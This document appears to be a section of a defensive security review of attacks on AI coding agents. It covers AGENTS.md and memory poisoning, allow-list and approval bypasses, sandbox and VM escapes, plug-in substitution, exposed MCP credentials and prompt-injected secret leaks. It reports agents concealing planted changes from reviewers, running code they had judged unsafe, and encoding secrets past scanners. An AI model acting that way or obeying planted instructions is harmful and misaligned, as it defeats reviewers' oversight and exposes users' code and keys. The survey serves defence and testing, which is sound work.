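A coding agent reads AGENTS.md to learn a project's conventions. NVIDIA's *Mitigating Indirect AGENTS.md Injection Attacks in Agentic Environments*, from April 2026, describes a red-team test of an attack on that file. The team wrote a harmless-looking software package and used it in a small project. When the package detected that it was running inside Codex, it overwrote AGENTS.md. Codex then followed the planted instructions, made an unrequested change to the program, and added a comment intended to keep the change out of the summary shown to reviewers.

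OpenAI replied that this doesn't add much risk beyond that of a compromised dependency. That is largely right about access, since a package that can rewrite AGENTS.md can probably also rewrite the source code. But an attacker who plants instructions also gets the agent to help write the change and describe it as harmless. A reviewer who reads only the agent's summary would have little reason to look further.

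The demonstration doesn't show that the planted file would outlast its session. Codex ran in an isolated environment, and the file wasn't part of the repository's history. It could persist if someone committed it or if the agent ran directly on a developer's machine.

OpenAI later went further than its first reply. eSecurity Planet's *Black Hat 2026* reports that researchers at the conference demonstrated persistent injection through writable AGENTS.md files in Codex workflows, and that OpenAI hardened the workflows and documented AGENTS.md as an untrusted input.

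### Controls on writing

Wang and colleagues instructed OpenClaw to show its owner any lasting change to its memory or identity files and wait for approval. The success rate of malicious writes fell from 87% to 5% on average, but the rate for legitimate updates also fell, from 100% to between 0.5% and 13.2% depending on the model. Wang and colleagues describe this as freezing the agent's ability to learn.

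The instruction told the agent to stop and ask, so many of the "blocked" updates were presumably waiting for an owner who could have approved them. Counting them all as lost seems too pessimistic. The drawbacks are that the owner has to answer a question about every note and might approve a false one. The bigger problem is that only the model enforced the rule, and with Sonnet 4.5 the attacker still got 16.8% of the malicious writes through.

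A second model can also judge each candidate note. In the strictest version of Torres and colleagues' defence, a model scores the note on seven questions, including how far to trust its source and whether it could change the agent's behaviour. Ordinary code rejects notes with bad scores, and another model checks whether the first one shows signs of manipulation. With three of the four models, this cut the share of false notes stored to 15%. Llama 3.1 8B still let 77% through, so the control depends heavily on the judge.

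Adding a screen that rechecks notes at retrieval brought the overall attack success rate below 12%, except with Llama, where it was 20%, and the agents lost little accuracy on ordinary work. However, Torres and colleagues chose the scoring weights by intuition, and their attackers didn't know about the defence. The adaptive attacks by Nasr and colleagues on other model-based defences are a good reason to expect worse results against attackers who know about this one.

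A narrower judge may not work across agents. Dong and colleagues wrote one prompt to catch claims that one patient's data is filed under another patient's number. It caught 131 of 135 attacks on one set of hospital records but none on the shopping agent. A general prompt to flag anything risky worked on more agents, but it also flagged 34 of 50 harmless questions about the same hospital records.

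Separating memory by user would remove MINJA's main assumption. Dong and colleagues object that an attacker could still take over an account. That is true, but needing to do so makes the attack much harder. They didn't test separation. For the example team, separating memory by project is probably more useful, because it would keep a false note from a public project out of sessions on private code, though it wouldn't protect other sessions on the public project.

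Xu and colleagues tested a different kind of separation. They kept the developers' rules and the users' preferences in separate stores and told the model that the rules take priority. With Claude Sonnet 4.5, the rate of risky tool choices fell to 2.8% in LangChain but only to 58.3% in LlamaIndex. With Gemini 2.5 Flash, it fell to 63.9% in LangChain and stayed at 100% in LlamaIndex. Again, only the model enforced the priority. The results also show that a defense that works in one harness may not work in another.

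### Labels, lineage and cleaning up

A provenance label records who wrote a note and where its content came from. A cryptographic signature can protect the label from tampering, but it doesn't solve the hardest case, in which the assistant summarizes a hostile issue in its own words. The signature then correctly identifies the assistant as the author, even though the content came from the issue.

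*Memlineage* (Ouyang and Hou, 2026) addresses this by also recording each new note's lineage, meaning the earlier texts that influenced it. Each link between a text and a note it influenced has a weight that estimates the strength of the influence. A note counts as untrusted if a chain of links leads to it from an outside source and every weight in the chain reaches a threshold $\tau$. The agent may still read the note, but ordinary code refuses any sensitive action that the note was used to justify.

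The threshold is hard to set, because the estimates can weaken with each rewriting. Ouyang and Hou consider a case in which the weight of the $K$-th link is

$$w_K = 0.9 \times 0.7^{K-1}$$

The first link has a weight of 0.9, so a threshold of 0.3 catches it. The fifth has a weight of about 0.22, so the same threshold would let a note through after five rewritings. The recommended threshold for chains of that length is 0.1 or lower, which presumably also marks more harmless notes as untrusted.

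Ouyang and Hou tested MemLineage mainly in a simulation with fixed attacks and no live model. It stopped all three kinds of memory attack, while signatures alone stopped one. A separate test used a real model and six AgentDojo banking tasks. After the researchers deliberately made the set-up vulnerable, the attack succeeded in all six tasks without lineage and in none with it. In the normal set-up, it succeeded in only one of the six without a defence. They left testing against attackers who probe the threshold for future work. The results show that the mechanism works when the weights are right, but provide much less evidence about how often they will be right.

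Expiry limits how long a false note can do damage, but Dong and colleagues point out that an attacker can plant the note shortly before the victim's request. Devarangadi Sunil and colleagues gave each note a trust score and gradually reduced trust in older notes. They found the threshold hard to set here too, since a strict one rejected every entry and a loose one missed subtle attacks.

Periodic review catches notes that look wrong, but it will miss attacks like the one in *Benign Alone, Harmful Together* (2026), which relies on several stored experiences that are each harmless alone. Rolling back to an earlier copy of the memory doesn't require anyone to identify every bad note, but it loses the good notes written since. With lineage records, a team could delete only the notes that descend from the hostile issue.

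Someone has to check that each control is running. Wang and colleagues installed a security skill in OpenClaw. The skill gives the agent a checklist to complete before risky actions. When they loaded it at the start of each session, knowledge attacks on Sonnet 4.5 succeeded 17.5% of the time. When they only installed it, the agent never opened it on its own, and the attacks succeeded 71.7% of the time.

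### The example assistant's memory file

The example team should first remove the shell's write access to the memory file. If only the harness's operating-system account can write to the file, neither a hostile package nor a manipulated shell command can edit it directly. The shell should also have no write access to AGENTS.md, which the assistant should be able to change only through a pull request that a developer reviews.

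The harness can then add each note itself, with the date, the session and a list of the outside texts the assistant had read by that point. This is cruder than lineage, because it treats everything the assistant writes after opening an issue as possibly influenced by that issue, but it doesn't rely on an estimate of influence that could be wrong. However, most of the assistant's sessions involve an issue or a crash report, so most notes would count as untrusted.

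To keep such notes useful, the team could split the file in two. Notes that a developer has approved would load in every session for that project. Unapproved notes would load only in sessions without the cloud key or access to private code, and would expire after, say, 30 days. Developers could approve notes in a weekly batch, which is less tedious than answering a question at every write but makes it easier to approve notes without reading them closely. They should see the source next to each note, since they would judge "the upload address has changed" very differently if it came from a stranger's issue.

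If both files were kept under version control, the team could restore the last good version after an incident and search the later notes for any that list the hostile issue as a source.

None of the experiments tested this exact arrangement, so the evidence column should be marked "design only" and the gap column "untested" once the team has built it. A simple first test is to file an issue containing a harmless false fact, let the assistant work on the issue, and check whether the fact appears in a new session that has the cloud key.

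## Security tests of released agents with shell access

Most of the experiments so far measured whether a model would follow planted text. People who test released products check whether the allow-lists, approval prompts and sandboxes around the model hold once it asks for a harmful command. Such a test can show that a control failed in a particular version and configuration, but not how often attackers succeed in ordinary use, because testers pick their targets, keep trying until something works and mostly publish the cases where a control failed. For example, *Agentic ProbLLMs* (2026) draws on a project that documented over two dozen previously unknown flaws in AI coding assistants during August 2025, but that count doesn't give an attack success rate.

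### What a shell command inherits

Unless something restricts it, a shell command runs as an ordinary process with all the access of the agent's operating-system account. It can read the account's files and its environment variables, which are named settings that one program passes to the next and which often contain keys. It can also open network connections from inside the company's network. Because it runs under the user's identity, other programs can't easily tell it from the developer. Any program that the command starts inherits the same access.

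Shell access usually gives an agent far more than its task needs. To investigate the checkout bug, the example assistant needs the project's files and a way to run the tests. On a developer's laptop, its shell commands could also read the developer's other projects and the cloud key.

Several layers can restrict this access:

| Layer | What it examines or restricts | What enforces it |
|---|---|---|
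| Refusal | The request, as the model understands it | Model |
| Command allow-list | The text of the proposed command | Harness |
| Human approval | Whatever the harness shows the approver | Harness |
| Approval by a model | The command and some of its context | Model, with the harness acting on its verdict |
| File-system limits | The files a process can read and write | Operating system |
| Network limits | The addresses a process can contact | Operating system, or a proxy outside the agent |
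| Separate kernel or machine | Everything beyond the virtual machine | Virtualisation software on the host |

Allow-lists and approvals apply before a command runs, whereas the last three layers limit what it can do while it runs. NVIDIA's *Practical Security Guidance for Sandboxing Agentic Workflows and Managing Execution Risk* explains that these limits are stronger because the harness can inspect a tool call and its arguments, but cannot monitor or control what happens once the command starts another program. An operating-system limit applies to every process in the sandbox, however it started.

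The team has to allow the command that runs the project's tests, because the assistant needs it constantly. But the command's effects depend on the test files, so anyone who can change a test file can change what the command does without changing its approved text. A sandbox that blocks outside connections refuses them whenever a process tries to open one, so nobody has to predict what the tests will do.

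### Allow-lists

*Lessons from Penetration Tests on Large-Scale Agent Systems* (Eykholt, Kirat and colleagues, 2026) describes how a fairly careful allow-list failed. The IBM Research team attacked two proprietary agent products in 2025. One was very similar to the example assistant. When a developer put a special tag on a GitHub issue, the agent read the issue and its comments, looked for the bug and could propose a patch. The team attacked a copy in an isolated cloud environment. They had the source code, which they say saved time but wasn't necessary.

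The product's developers allowed its shell to run only certain commands, chosen mainly because the assistant had often used them in benchmark tests. They also banned some of those commands' options and the operators that redirect output. The harness parsed each command to check it against these rules. The testers could still run whatever they liked, because some of the permitted utilities have little-known features that can start other programs. An attacker could exploit this just by filing an issue and waiting for someone to tag it.

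The list of permitted programs was based on what the assistant needed, but those programs can do other things too. Banning more options would fix the cases the testers found, but the developers would have to know every feature of every permitted program to be sure no others remained.

*A Systematic Security Evaluation of OpenClaw and Its Variants* (Wang, Gao and colleagues, 2026) reports the same kind of weakness in file access. OpenClaw's file tools didn't properly check which file a requested path led to, so some requests reached files outside the workspace. The attacker also got some commands past review by encoding them, and the model then decoded and ran them.

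Eykholt and colleagues also caused harm using only commands on the allow-list. When an issue contained a false error trace that didn't match the code, the assistant often treated the issue as correct. The testers could then get it to edit its own copy of the repository to fit the issue and recommend a bad patch. A sandbox wouldn't prevent this, since the assistant is supposed to edit the project's code. A developer would have to catch the bad patch in review.

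### Approval by people and by models

In IBM's test, the tag on the issue was the only approval. The product's developers told the testers that a user who applied it was "consenting to any and all actions performed by the agent". But GitHub shows people a formatted version of an issue and gives the agent the raw text. Eykholt and colleagues could hide instructions that appeared only in the raw text, so a careful developer could read the whole page, see only an ordinary bug report and tag it.

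In June 2026, Mozilla's 0DIN security team demonstrated an attack that uses a repository containing no malicious code. According to Help Net Security's *Mozilla warns of indirect prompt injection risk in AI coding agents*, the project's setup instructions look normal, but a package fails on first use and displays an instruction to run another setup step. An agent such as Claude Code runs that step to recover from the error. The step fetches and runs harmful commands from outside the repository, where a reviewer reading its files would not find them. These commands give the attacker remote control with the developer's privileges. The attack was a proof of concept, so it has no success rate.

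0DIN recommends that agents show what a command will execute as well as its text. That would help with scripts already on the machine, but less here, because the attacker controls what the outside server returns and can change it after the approval.

The software company Hyrax (2026) reported a flaw in Kiro, a coding agent from Amazon's cloud division AWS. After a user approved fetching a web address, the agent changed the file that controls which code Kiro runs. Kiro reloaded that file regardless of how the user answered the warning. AWS had deployed a fix by 3 April 2026, but the public advisory did not appear until 22 July. A team that relied on advisories would have had no reason to update for more than three months.

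In all three cases, an attentive approver would probably have said yes. Inattention makes approval even less reliable. Like Meta, NVIDIA worries that people start approving risky actions without reading them, but this worry is based on experience, and NVIDIA gives no figures for how quickly attention declines.

Some agents ask the user for approval less often by letting a model decide which commands are safe. Heidy Khlaaf and Boyan Milanov of the AI Now Institute attacked this feature in Claude Code and Codex in July 2026. Infosecurity Magazine's *Anthropic and OpenAI Security Tools Could Fuel Cyber-Attacks, Researchers Warn* reports that they planted documentation in an open-source library to present a harmful script as a routine security check. The user asked only for a review of the library, and the agent ran the script without asking for approval. The attack worked on Claude Code with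 three recent models and on Codex with GPT-5.5. It shows that text written to mislead an agent may also mislead the model that judges its commands.

In *Don't Let the Claw Grip Your Hand*, Shan, Xin and colleagues (2026) combined these ideas in an extra approval layer for OpenClaw. It has an allow-list, 35 patterns for risky commands, a model that judges intent, and a person who decides the high-risk cases. They ran 47 attack scenarios with each of six models. OpenClaw resisted 17% to 83% of the scenarios without the layer, depending on the model, and 19% to 92% with it. The lowest result improved by about one scenario and the highest by about four, although for some models the layer stopped as many as eight attacks that had succeeded without it.

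OpenClaw did worst against attempts to reach files outside the workspace, resisting 17% on average. But in the tests without the extra layer, the harness only logged these attempts and didn't block them. The low figure therefore mostly measures how often models stay inside a directory when nothing forces them to. It doesn't show that attackers can break out of an operating-system sandbox 83% of the time.

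A model's refusal can still stop a real attack. Pillar Security describes a campaign against popular GitHub repositories in which the attacker replaced a project's AI configuration file with hostile instructions. Claude Code detected and refused the instructions within 82 seconds, and was the only control in the campaign that stopped an attack at the point of execution. One refusal isn't enough to tell how often the model would refuse, but it shows why the model's resistance is worth having as one of several layers of defense.

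### Safe steps that add up to a leak

Many teams run coding agents in automated workflows that start whenever someone files an issue or proposes a change. Nobody approves each step, so the harness has to handle every decision about what to trust. Elad Meged of the security firm Novee tested three vendors' agents in the vendors' own repositories. Help Net Security's *An AI agent can pass every safety check and still leak secrets* covered the findings before he presented them in August 2026, and eSecurity Planet reported the vendors' responses.

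| Product | Configuration | What failed | Vendor's response |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Code Action | Default | The harness approved commands as safe, and secrets leaked | Anthropic paid bounties, released several patches and assigned CVE-2026-54316 |
| Gemini CLI | Google's recommended settings for untrusted input | The harness didn't enforce a restriction that the operator had set | Google rated the flaw 10.0 out of 10 and changed how the tool decides what to trust in automated use |
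| Codex CLI | Default sandbox, with several stages sharing a workspace | Planted instructions from one stage became trusted input to the next | OpenAI separated the stages in its own repository |

The Claude Code Action result is the most instructive because two steps that were each acceptable could together publish a secret. The harness let the agent run a command because the command only read data, then posted the output on the public thread by default. By the last round, Meged was recovering secrets with no connection to an attacker's server, no file writes and nothing in the logs.

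Meged says that every patch closed the hole he had reported, and that he also learned from it where to look next. He argues that harnesses should check again when a result is used, rather than rely only on an earlier "safe" label. For the example assistant, this means checking a reply for secrets before posting it on a public issue, even if the whole reply came from a permitted command.

Novee builds agents for automated penetration testing, so it has an interest in alarming results. But the vendors' patches are good evidence that the flaws were real. Their practical impact is less clear. PointGuard AI's *GitHub Issues Turn AI Coding Agents Against CI/CD (CVE-2026-54316, CVE-2026-12537)* notes that nobody had confirmed widespread exploitation when Novee disclosed them.

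### Code that bypasses the shell tool

A team can strictly limit the shell tool and still leave other code on the machine unrestricted. Plug-ins are the main example. Red Hat (2026) warns that all components of a Claude Code plug-in run outside any sandbox, with the user's full permissions. Once the user approves the installation, the plug-in can call commands, scripts and MCP servers without separate approval.

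One control is to pin each plug-in to a reviewed version by its commit hash, which identifies one exact state of the code. In September 2026, the security firm AIR disclosed a flaw called Plugin4Shell (Help Net Security, *Zero-click RCE vulnerability hit four major AI coding agents, two remain unpatched*, 2026). Claude Code, Codex, GitHub Copilot and Gemini CLI all requested the pinned version but didn't check that they had received it. An attacker who controlled the plug-in's repository could therefore supply different code while the pin still looked correct. Claude Code and Codex also update plug-ins in the background by default, so the new code could arrive without the user doing anything.

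Anthropic fixed the flaw in Claude Code 2.1.179 and OpenAI fixed it in Codex 0.146.0. Google did not fix Gemini CLI, which it had either already stopped supporting or chose to drop instead, and told users to move to its newer agent, Antigravity. Microsoft had released no fix for Copilot. According to IlSoftware.it's *Plugin4Shell, falla zero-click negli agenti AI*, GitHub replied that its platform blocks names that imitate commit hashes, which the attack on Copilot requires. The researchers objected that Copilot also accepts plug-ins hosted elsewhere. Both points seem right, so a team that uses Copilot could at least refuse plug-ins hosted outside GitHub.

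AIR built working exploits against all four agents, but its claim that the whole attack chain is "proven end to end" is too strong. It had shown separately that one of its own plug-ins could spread to more than 26,000 agents, and that attackers could take over skills from their original maintainers. Neither result shows that anyone has used Plugin4Shell against a real victim. AIR also has products to sell. It says that no marketplace can guarantee protection on its own, but also that customers who used its marketplace and filter were unaffected.

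Files in a repository can also run code before any sandbox exists. PointGuard AI reports that in older versions of Gemini CLI, a crafted settings file could execute commands on the host before the sandbox started. *It Escaped Three Times*, from the security newsletter Pixee, summarises a similar finding by Manifold Security that eight flaws in seven command-line coding agents let a repository's own Git settings run commands as the developer. Four were still unpatched on 1 September. Restricting the shell tool would not prevent these attacks, because the harness itself reads the settings.

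### What "sandboxed" means in each product

Both products IBM tested ran the agent's code in a container, which gives a group of processes its own view of the system but normally shares the host's kernel. Neither container restricted the agent much. Eykholt and colleagues opened a connection from the issue assistant's container to a server they controlled. They could also reach internal cloud storage that held copies of other repositories, so one hostile issue could have exposed code from unrelated projects.

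The second product was a platform on which customers design their own agents. When the testers asked an agent there to write code that would give them remote access, the model identified the code as potentially unsafe but ran it anyway. A debugging page also let customers run their own code without involving a model. The container had unrestricted outbound network access and contained certificates and internal addresses. Some data remained in storage between runs, so one customer might have been able to read another's data.

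The development team had assumed its existing cloud security would be enough, since it had protected ordinary applications. The team's monitoring didn't flag the attacks because the traffic came from trusted internal services.

Sandbox defaults also vary between products. Codex CLI enables a sandbox by default, but only for its own shell tool. In February 2026, OpenClaw had a container sandbox for tools, but its main session ran outside it by default, usually with the user's privileges. Eykholt and colleagues point out that a hijacked session could then rewrite OpenClaw's configuration or code and turn off its other protections.

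Because defaults change, the team should check the installed version and record what its sandbox covers. OpenClaw's settings are also easy to get wrong because its allow-lists apply at several levels, with complicated rules about which one takes priority. An audit may miss a setting that is valid but isn't what the user intended.

A virtual machine with its own kernel is a stronger boundary than a container, but it isn't absolute. Pixee reports that the security firm Trail of Bits told the model GPT 5.6-Cyber to escape from a virtual machine, and that the model did so three times, the last time using previously unknown flaws it had found itself. This was a specialised model told to break out, so the result is weak evidence of how often a hijacked coding assistant would escape. Even so, it is safer for the team to keep anything that would be disastrous to lose off the host.

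### Comparing OpenClaw with its variants

Several companies sell products built on OpenClaw. Wang, Gao and colleagues tested OpenClaw and five of these products with 205 attack entries in 13 categories, from gathering information about a network to destroying data. The table covers the products whose model they identify. The last column leaves out the two information-gathering categories, reconnaissance and discovery, for reasons explained below.

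| Product | Model | All 205 entries | Credential access (14 entries) | Without information gathering (162 entries) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenClaw | GPT-5.4 mini | 19.5% | 0% | 8.6% |
| OpenClaw | Kimi K2.5 | 24.4% | 28.6% | 14.8% |
| KimiClaw | Kimi K2.5 | 41.0% | 14.3% | 30.9% |
| AutoClaw | GLM-4.6V | 49.8% | 57.1% | 41.4% |
| QClaw | Claude Sonnet 4 | 55.1% | 85.7% | 46.3% |

The percentages are the share of attacks that succeeded. QClaw, a desktop assistant from Tencent, failed 113 of the 205 entries, including 12 of the 14 that tried to obtain credentials. The paper gives QClaw's overall rate as 54.85%, apparently from dividing by 206 instead of 205. The table corrects this small error, which also affects the paper's other overall rates.

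Most of the entries are direct instructions to the agent, not text planted in an issue or web page, so a "success" often means that the agent did what its apparent user asked. Some of the information-gathering entries are also everyday developer tasks, such as listing a computer's network connections, and an agent that refused them all would be worse at debugging. Leaving those two categories out lowers every rate but doesn't change the order of the products, and QClaw still fails almost half of the remaining entries.

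The two rows with Kimi K2.5 are the most useful comparison because only the product differs. KimiClaw failed 41.0% of the entries and OpenClaw 24.4%. For lateral movement, where an attacker moves from one machine to others on the same network, the rates were 66.7% and 8.3%. The harness and its settings therefore seem to matter a great deal. QClaw's position is harder to explain because it differs from the others in both model and harness.

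Wang, Gao and colleagues describe QClaw as running inside a Tencent security sandbox that strictly isolates the local environment, which makes its credential result surprising. The credentials may have been inside the sandbox, which protects what is outside it, so the agent could read them without escaping.

### NVIDIA's required controls

NVIDIA's red team treats three controls as mandatory for agents that run commands.

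*Limits on outbound network access* stop a hijacked process from contacting arbitrary addresses. NVIDIA calls for a short list of permitted destinations, with manual approval for anything else. It also calls for limits on domain-name system (DNS) lookups, which computers use to find addresses, because an attacker can use them to send data. 0DIN's demonstration delivered its harmful commands through a DNS record, so a team that filtered only web traffic would have missed that step.

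*No writes outside the workspace* protects files that other programs run or trust. A shell's startup file is an obvious target because whatever an attacker adds to it will run outside the sandbox the next time the developer opens a terminal.

*No writes to configuration files* applies even inside the workspace, because these files can define commands that run automatically, often outside the sandbox. NVIDIA doesn't want the agent to be able to change them even with the user's approval, so a developer would have to edit them by hand.

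The next table matches these controls to the failures above. The matches follow from the published descriptions, since the testers didn't repeat their attacks with NVIDIA's controls in place.

| Failure | Required control that would help | What would remain |
|---|---|---|
| IBM's testers and 0DIN gain remote control | Limits on outbound access | Damage inside the workspace |
| Claude Code and Codex run a harmful script for AI Now | Limits on outbound access; no writes outside the workspace | Changes to the project's own code |
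| Kiro rewrites its configuration; Codex passes planted instructions between stages | No writes to configuration files | Hostile configuration that arrives with a repository |
| Gemini CLI runs a repository's settings before the sandbox starts | None | The whole attack |
| Claude Code Action leaks a secret without contacting an attacker's server | None | The whole attack |
| Plugin4Shell replaces a reviewed plug-in | None, unless plug-ins run inside the sandbox | Whatever the plug-in can reach |

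NVIDIA's required controls work well against remote control, the most serious result in several of the tests. They are much less effective when data leaves through a permitted channel or hostile code runs outside the sandbox. Some of these cases are covered by NVIDIA's recommended controls, which include sandboxing the whole development environment with its plug-ins and keeping secrets out of the agent's process. A team that adopted only the required controls would still be exposed to two of the worst failures in the table, so the distinction between required and recommended seems too lenient for an agent that reads issues written by strangers.

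NVIDIA's scheme also reduces the number of approvals. The agent can read and write freely in its workspace, except for the configuration files, and it can't access certain critical files outside the workspace even with the user's approval. A person decides only the unusual cases, and each approval should apply only once.

### The example assistant's shell row

The example team could run the shell in a disposable virtual machine, under its own operating-system account, with a copy of only the project it is working on. The shell needs the network only to download packages, so the team can limit it to a download-only package mirror. Pushes to the repository would go through a separate tool in the harness, so the shell wouldn't need to contact the repository host. The web-page tool needs to reach many more addresses, which is another reason to keep it outside the shell.

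The ban on shell writes to the memory file and AGENTS.md should also cover the configuration. The harness should start the sandbox before it reads any settings from a repository.

The shell row of the control-gap map needs several lines because one limit can fail while the others work. The last line covers installed tools, which had no control until now.

| Surface or path | Asset | Control | What enforces it | Evidence | Gap |
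|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Shell tool: network | Private code, customer data | Connections only to the package mirror, with filtered DNS | Operating system and proxy | Design only | Untested |
| Shell tool: files | Other projects, the cloud key | Access only to the project copy | Operating system | Design only | Untested |
| Shell tool: configuration | Approval gate, memory, log settings | Read-only for the shell's account | Operating system | Design only | Untested |
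| Shell tool: host machine | The developer's computer | Disposable virtual machine | Virtualisation software on the host | Design only; Trail of Bits reports escapes from another virtual machine | Untested |
| Shell tool: exceptions | All of the above | A developer approves each exception | Harness | Approval failed in tests of other products | Untested; depends on what the developer sees |
| Installed tools and plug-ins | All of the above | Reviewed version, checked after download and run inside the sandbox | Harness for the version, operating system for the sandbox | Pinning failed in Claude Code before 2.1.179 and Codex before 0.146.0 | Missing until the team confirms both parts |

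The team can test most of these lines without a real attack. It can add to the project's tests a harmless script that tries to contact a server the team owns, create an empty file outside the workspace and change an unused configuration setting. All three attempts should fail. The script should be in the tests because the assistant then starts it through a command the team already allows, which a control that only examines command text would let through. The team should run the script again after every update.

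## Measurements of how agents hold credentials

A sandbox can keep the example assistant's shell from accessing the cloud key, but the assistant still needs the key for some of its work. An attacker can therefore steal the key by copying it, or misuse it by getting the assistant to make a harmful call with it. Hiding a credential from the model helps only against theft, because an attacker can misuse it without seeing it.

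### From issue to revocation

A service issues the credential and decides what it permits and for how long. A developer might create an API key by hand and give it no expiry date, or the harness might obtain a token through OAuth, a standard that lets a user grant a program limited access to an account without sharing the password.

Trend Micro's *Beware of MCP Hardcoded Credentials* describes two places to store the credential. The MCP server that connects the agent to the service can hold it, either in its code or as a value it receives at run time, or the agent's configuration can supply it. Trend Micro considers using the agent's configuration safer in theory, if the agent uses a freshly obtained OAuth token and keeps it in a vault, a dedicated store for secrets.

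Many agents store credentials much more simply. Ying, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *Uncovering Security Threats and Architecting Defenses in Autonomous Agents*, report that OpenClaw frequently keeps API keys in unencrypted Markdown files or small local databases, alongside the agent's intermediate notes. An attacker may be able to get such a key without breaking into the machine, by tricking the agent into reading its own memory folder.

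When the agent calls a tool, the credential is sent with the request. Defra, the UK's environment department, describes this for Microsoft's Azure DevOps MCP server in guidance it has since replaced. The agent sends a tool request to the server on the developer's machine, and the server uses a locally cached credential to contact Microsoft's cloud. Local execution, which the guidance gives as a reason to trust the design, only determines where the credential is stored. What the agent can reach in the cloud still depends on the credential's permissions.

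Copies of a credential accumulate as an agent runs. A program passes its environment variables to the programs it starts, a tool may print a key in an error message, and the harness may save that message to memory or a log. Deleting one copy leaves the others working, but revoking the credential at the service that issued it disables them all.

### Scans of exposed servers

An MCP server often involves two credentials. The agent may have to present one to the server, and the server may hold another for the service behind it, such as a customer database. If the server doesn't require a credential from the agent, anyone who can reach the server can use the service through the credential it holds.

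For *A First Measurement Study on Authentication Security in Real-World Remote MCP Servers*, Zhou, Zhang and colleagues (2026) used two search engines that index internet-connected systems to find 28,715 candidate addresses. They sent each one MCP's opening message and kept the 7,973 that answered correctly. They manually checked 100 of these and found one false positive.

| What the server asks of a client | Servers | Share |
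|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 3,233 | 40.55% |
| A static token or API key | 2,312 | 29.00% |
| OAuth | 2,428 | 30.45% |

The 29% is the closest figure here to a count of long-lived keys, but it measures the type of credential rather than how long each key stays in use, so it may include keys that change every week.

The 40.55% is probably less serious than it sounds, because most of the open servers that Zhou and colleagues checked in a random sample were tests or demonstrations with no apparent sensitive data. But one was a company's internal customer database, from which anyone could retrieve over 5,000 records with names, addresses and phone numbers.

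The totals may also count some deployments more than once. Zhou and colleagues first removed duplicate addresses, but when they examined 1,118 of the OAuth servers more closely, they discarded 387 as redundant and another 32 that turned out to require no authentication. If the open servers contain a different proportion of duplicates, the true share could be higher or lower than 40.55%.

*Exposed by Design* (Padilla, 2026) reports a more dramatic figure, with 380 of 414 tested servers (91.8%) lacking OAuth. Padilla, an independent researcher who publishes as CobaltoSec, collected addresses from eleven sources, including package registries and certificate logs. Four scans between 15 and 24 July 2026 confirmed 640 servers, of which Padilla tested 414.

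In the discussion, Padilla calls these servers "unauthenticated", which is wrong for any that require an API key. The comparable figure from Zhou and colleagues is 69.55%, the sum of their first two rows. In the one scan where Padilla counted servers whose tools needed no credential, 106 out of 464 (23%) did not need one. Padilla also writes that testing was limited to servers with no authentication requirement. That is hard to reconcile with the API keys and OAuth logins in the results, but any such selection would raise the 91.8%.

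Padilla also reports 687 tools that offer shell access without requiring a credential. Padilla identified them by their names, descriptions and parameters, and sent nothing beyond harmless test commands. The figure counts tools, and one server can offer many. Some of the tools may run in disposable sandboxes where a stranger could do little harm.

Padilla also reports exposed tokens on 18 of the 414 servers, and 29 servers that would send web requests to addresses an attacker chose. The second flaw can expose cloud credentials, because many cloud machines can request temporary keys from a metadata service at an internal address. Padilla concluded that one server could reach this address because a request to it took 11.9 seconds, compared with 0.3 seconds for a baseline request. This is weak evidence, because a metadata service normally answers in milliseconds and a 12-second wait could just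 as well mean that the connection failed slowly.

Of the 464 servers in the scan of 21 July, 193 had disappeared three days later, so any single count is unreliable. The keys those servers held could still be used, because shutting down a server does not revoke them.

MITRE reports that on 25 January 2026 a security researcher found hundreds of control interfaces for OpenClaw agents on the public internet. An exposed interface allowed both theft and misuse, because the researcher could read credentials for connected applications in the configuration file and give the agent orders through its chat window. MITRE doesn't give an exact count or the total number of installations, so we can't calculate what share were exposed.

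All three scans miss agents and MCP servers that only the local machine can reach. Padilla thinks most MCP servers may be of this kind. The scans would miss the example assistant's file tools and keys for the same reason. They are good evidence that people put unprotected servers online, but much weaker evidence about how developers keep keys on their laptops.

### What the MCP rules require

The first MCP specification, from November 2024, did not require authentication for remote servers. According to Zhou and colleagues, the March 2025 revision made OAuth 2.1 the framework for authentication over HTTP and required clients to use PKCE. With PKCE, the client generates a one-time secret and sends only a value derived from it when the user logs in. The client then sends the secret itself when it exchanges the login code for a token. An attacker who intercepts the code can't exchange it without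 the secret.

The June 2025 revision required a check of each token's intended recipient, so a token for one server shouldn't work at another. The November 2025 release changed how a program requesting access identifies itself to a server. The preferred method is now for the program to publish a document about itself. Dynamic registration, in which an unknown program signs itself up, remains mainly for compatibility with older software.

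Padilla describes OAuth as optional because a server can still require no authorization. Padilla wants authentication to be on unless developers explicitly switch it off, which is sensible given how many of the open servers seem to be demonstrations put online in a hurry.

Zhou and colleagues tested 119 OAuth servers and found 325 flaws, with at least one in every server. Flaws in dynamic registration affected 96.6% of the servers. In a typical case, the server lets any program register and name the address that should receive login codes. An attacker registers their own address and sends the victim a login link. The victim sees a genuine login page and approves, and the attacker receives the code. Zhou and colleagues confirmed each flaw by hand but did not enter real users' accounts.

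The 119 servers are those that offered dynamic registration and let an outsider complete a login, so they are not a random sample. Zhou and colleagues excluded 316 others because of strict company access controls. The finding that every server has a flaw therefore applies only to the most open part of the OAuth group, about 5% of it. But 81 of the 119 also connected to another service on the user's behalf, so an attacker who stole a login to one of them could also get into the user's account on that service.

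### Stealing the secret

Automated coding agents often receive their keys as environment variables. Techzine's *AI agents on GitHub leak API keys via prompt injection* describes how Aonan Guan and researchers from Johns Hopkins University extracted such keys from three agents: Anthropic's Claude Code Security Review, Google's Gemini CLI Action and GitHub's Copilot Agent. The team wrote instructions into the titles and text of issues and pull requests. The agents then published the keys on GitHub, so the team needed no server of its own.

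GitHub had tried hardest to prevent credential leaks. It removed sensitive variables from the environment of shell commands, scanned output for secrets and restricted network connections. But a shell command could still read all the variables from the parent process. The agent then used a simple encoding to get the secrets past the scanner and sent them out in an ordinary push to the repository. Four credentials leaked this way. Filtering the shell's variables is of little use if the shell can inspect the process that started it, so the team would be safer running the harness and the shell under separate accounts or, better, on separate machines.

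An attacker can also skip the model and run code directly. In August 2025, attackers published malicious versions of Nx, a popular tool for building software, on the npm package registry. The code ran on installation and collected tokens and keys. Where it found an AI command-line tool such as Claude Code or Gemini CLI, it also prompted that tool to search the disk for files likely to contain secrets. It then used the victims' GitHub access to publish what it found.

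Hu and colleagues studied how cheaply an attacker could produce malicious tools for agents. Their program, MalTool, prompts a coding model to write a tool with one specified harmful behaviour. A verifier checks that the behaviour works and that the code differs enough from earlier examples. If either check fails, MalTool prompts the model again with feedback. The 13 behaviours include searching the .env file for credentials, sending that file to an outside server and running up charges with a stolen key.

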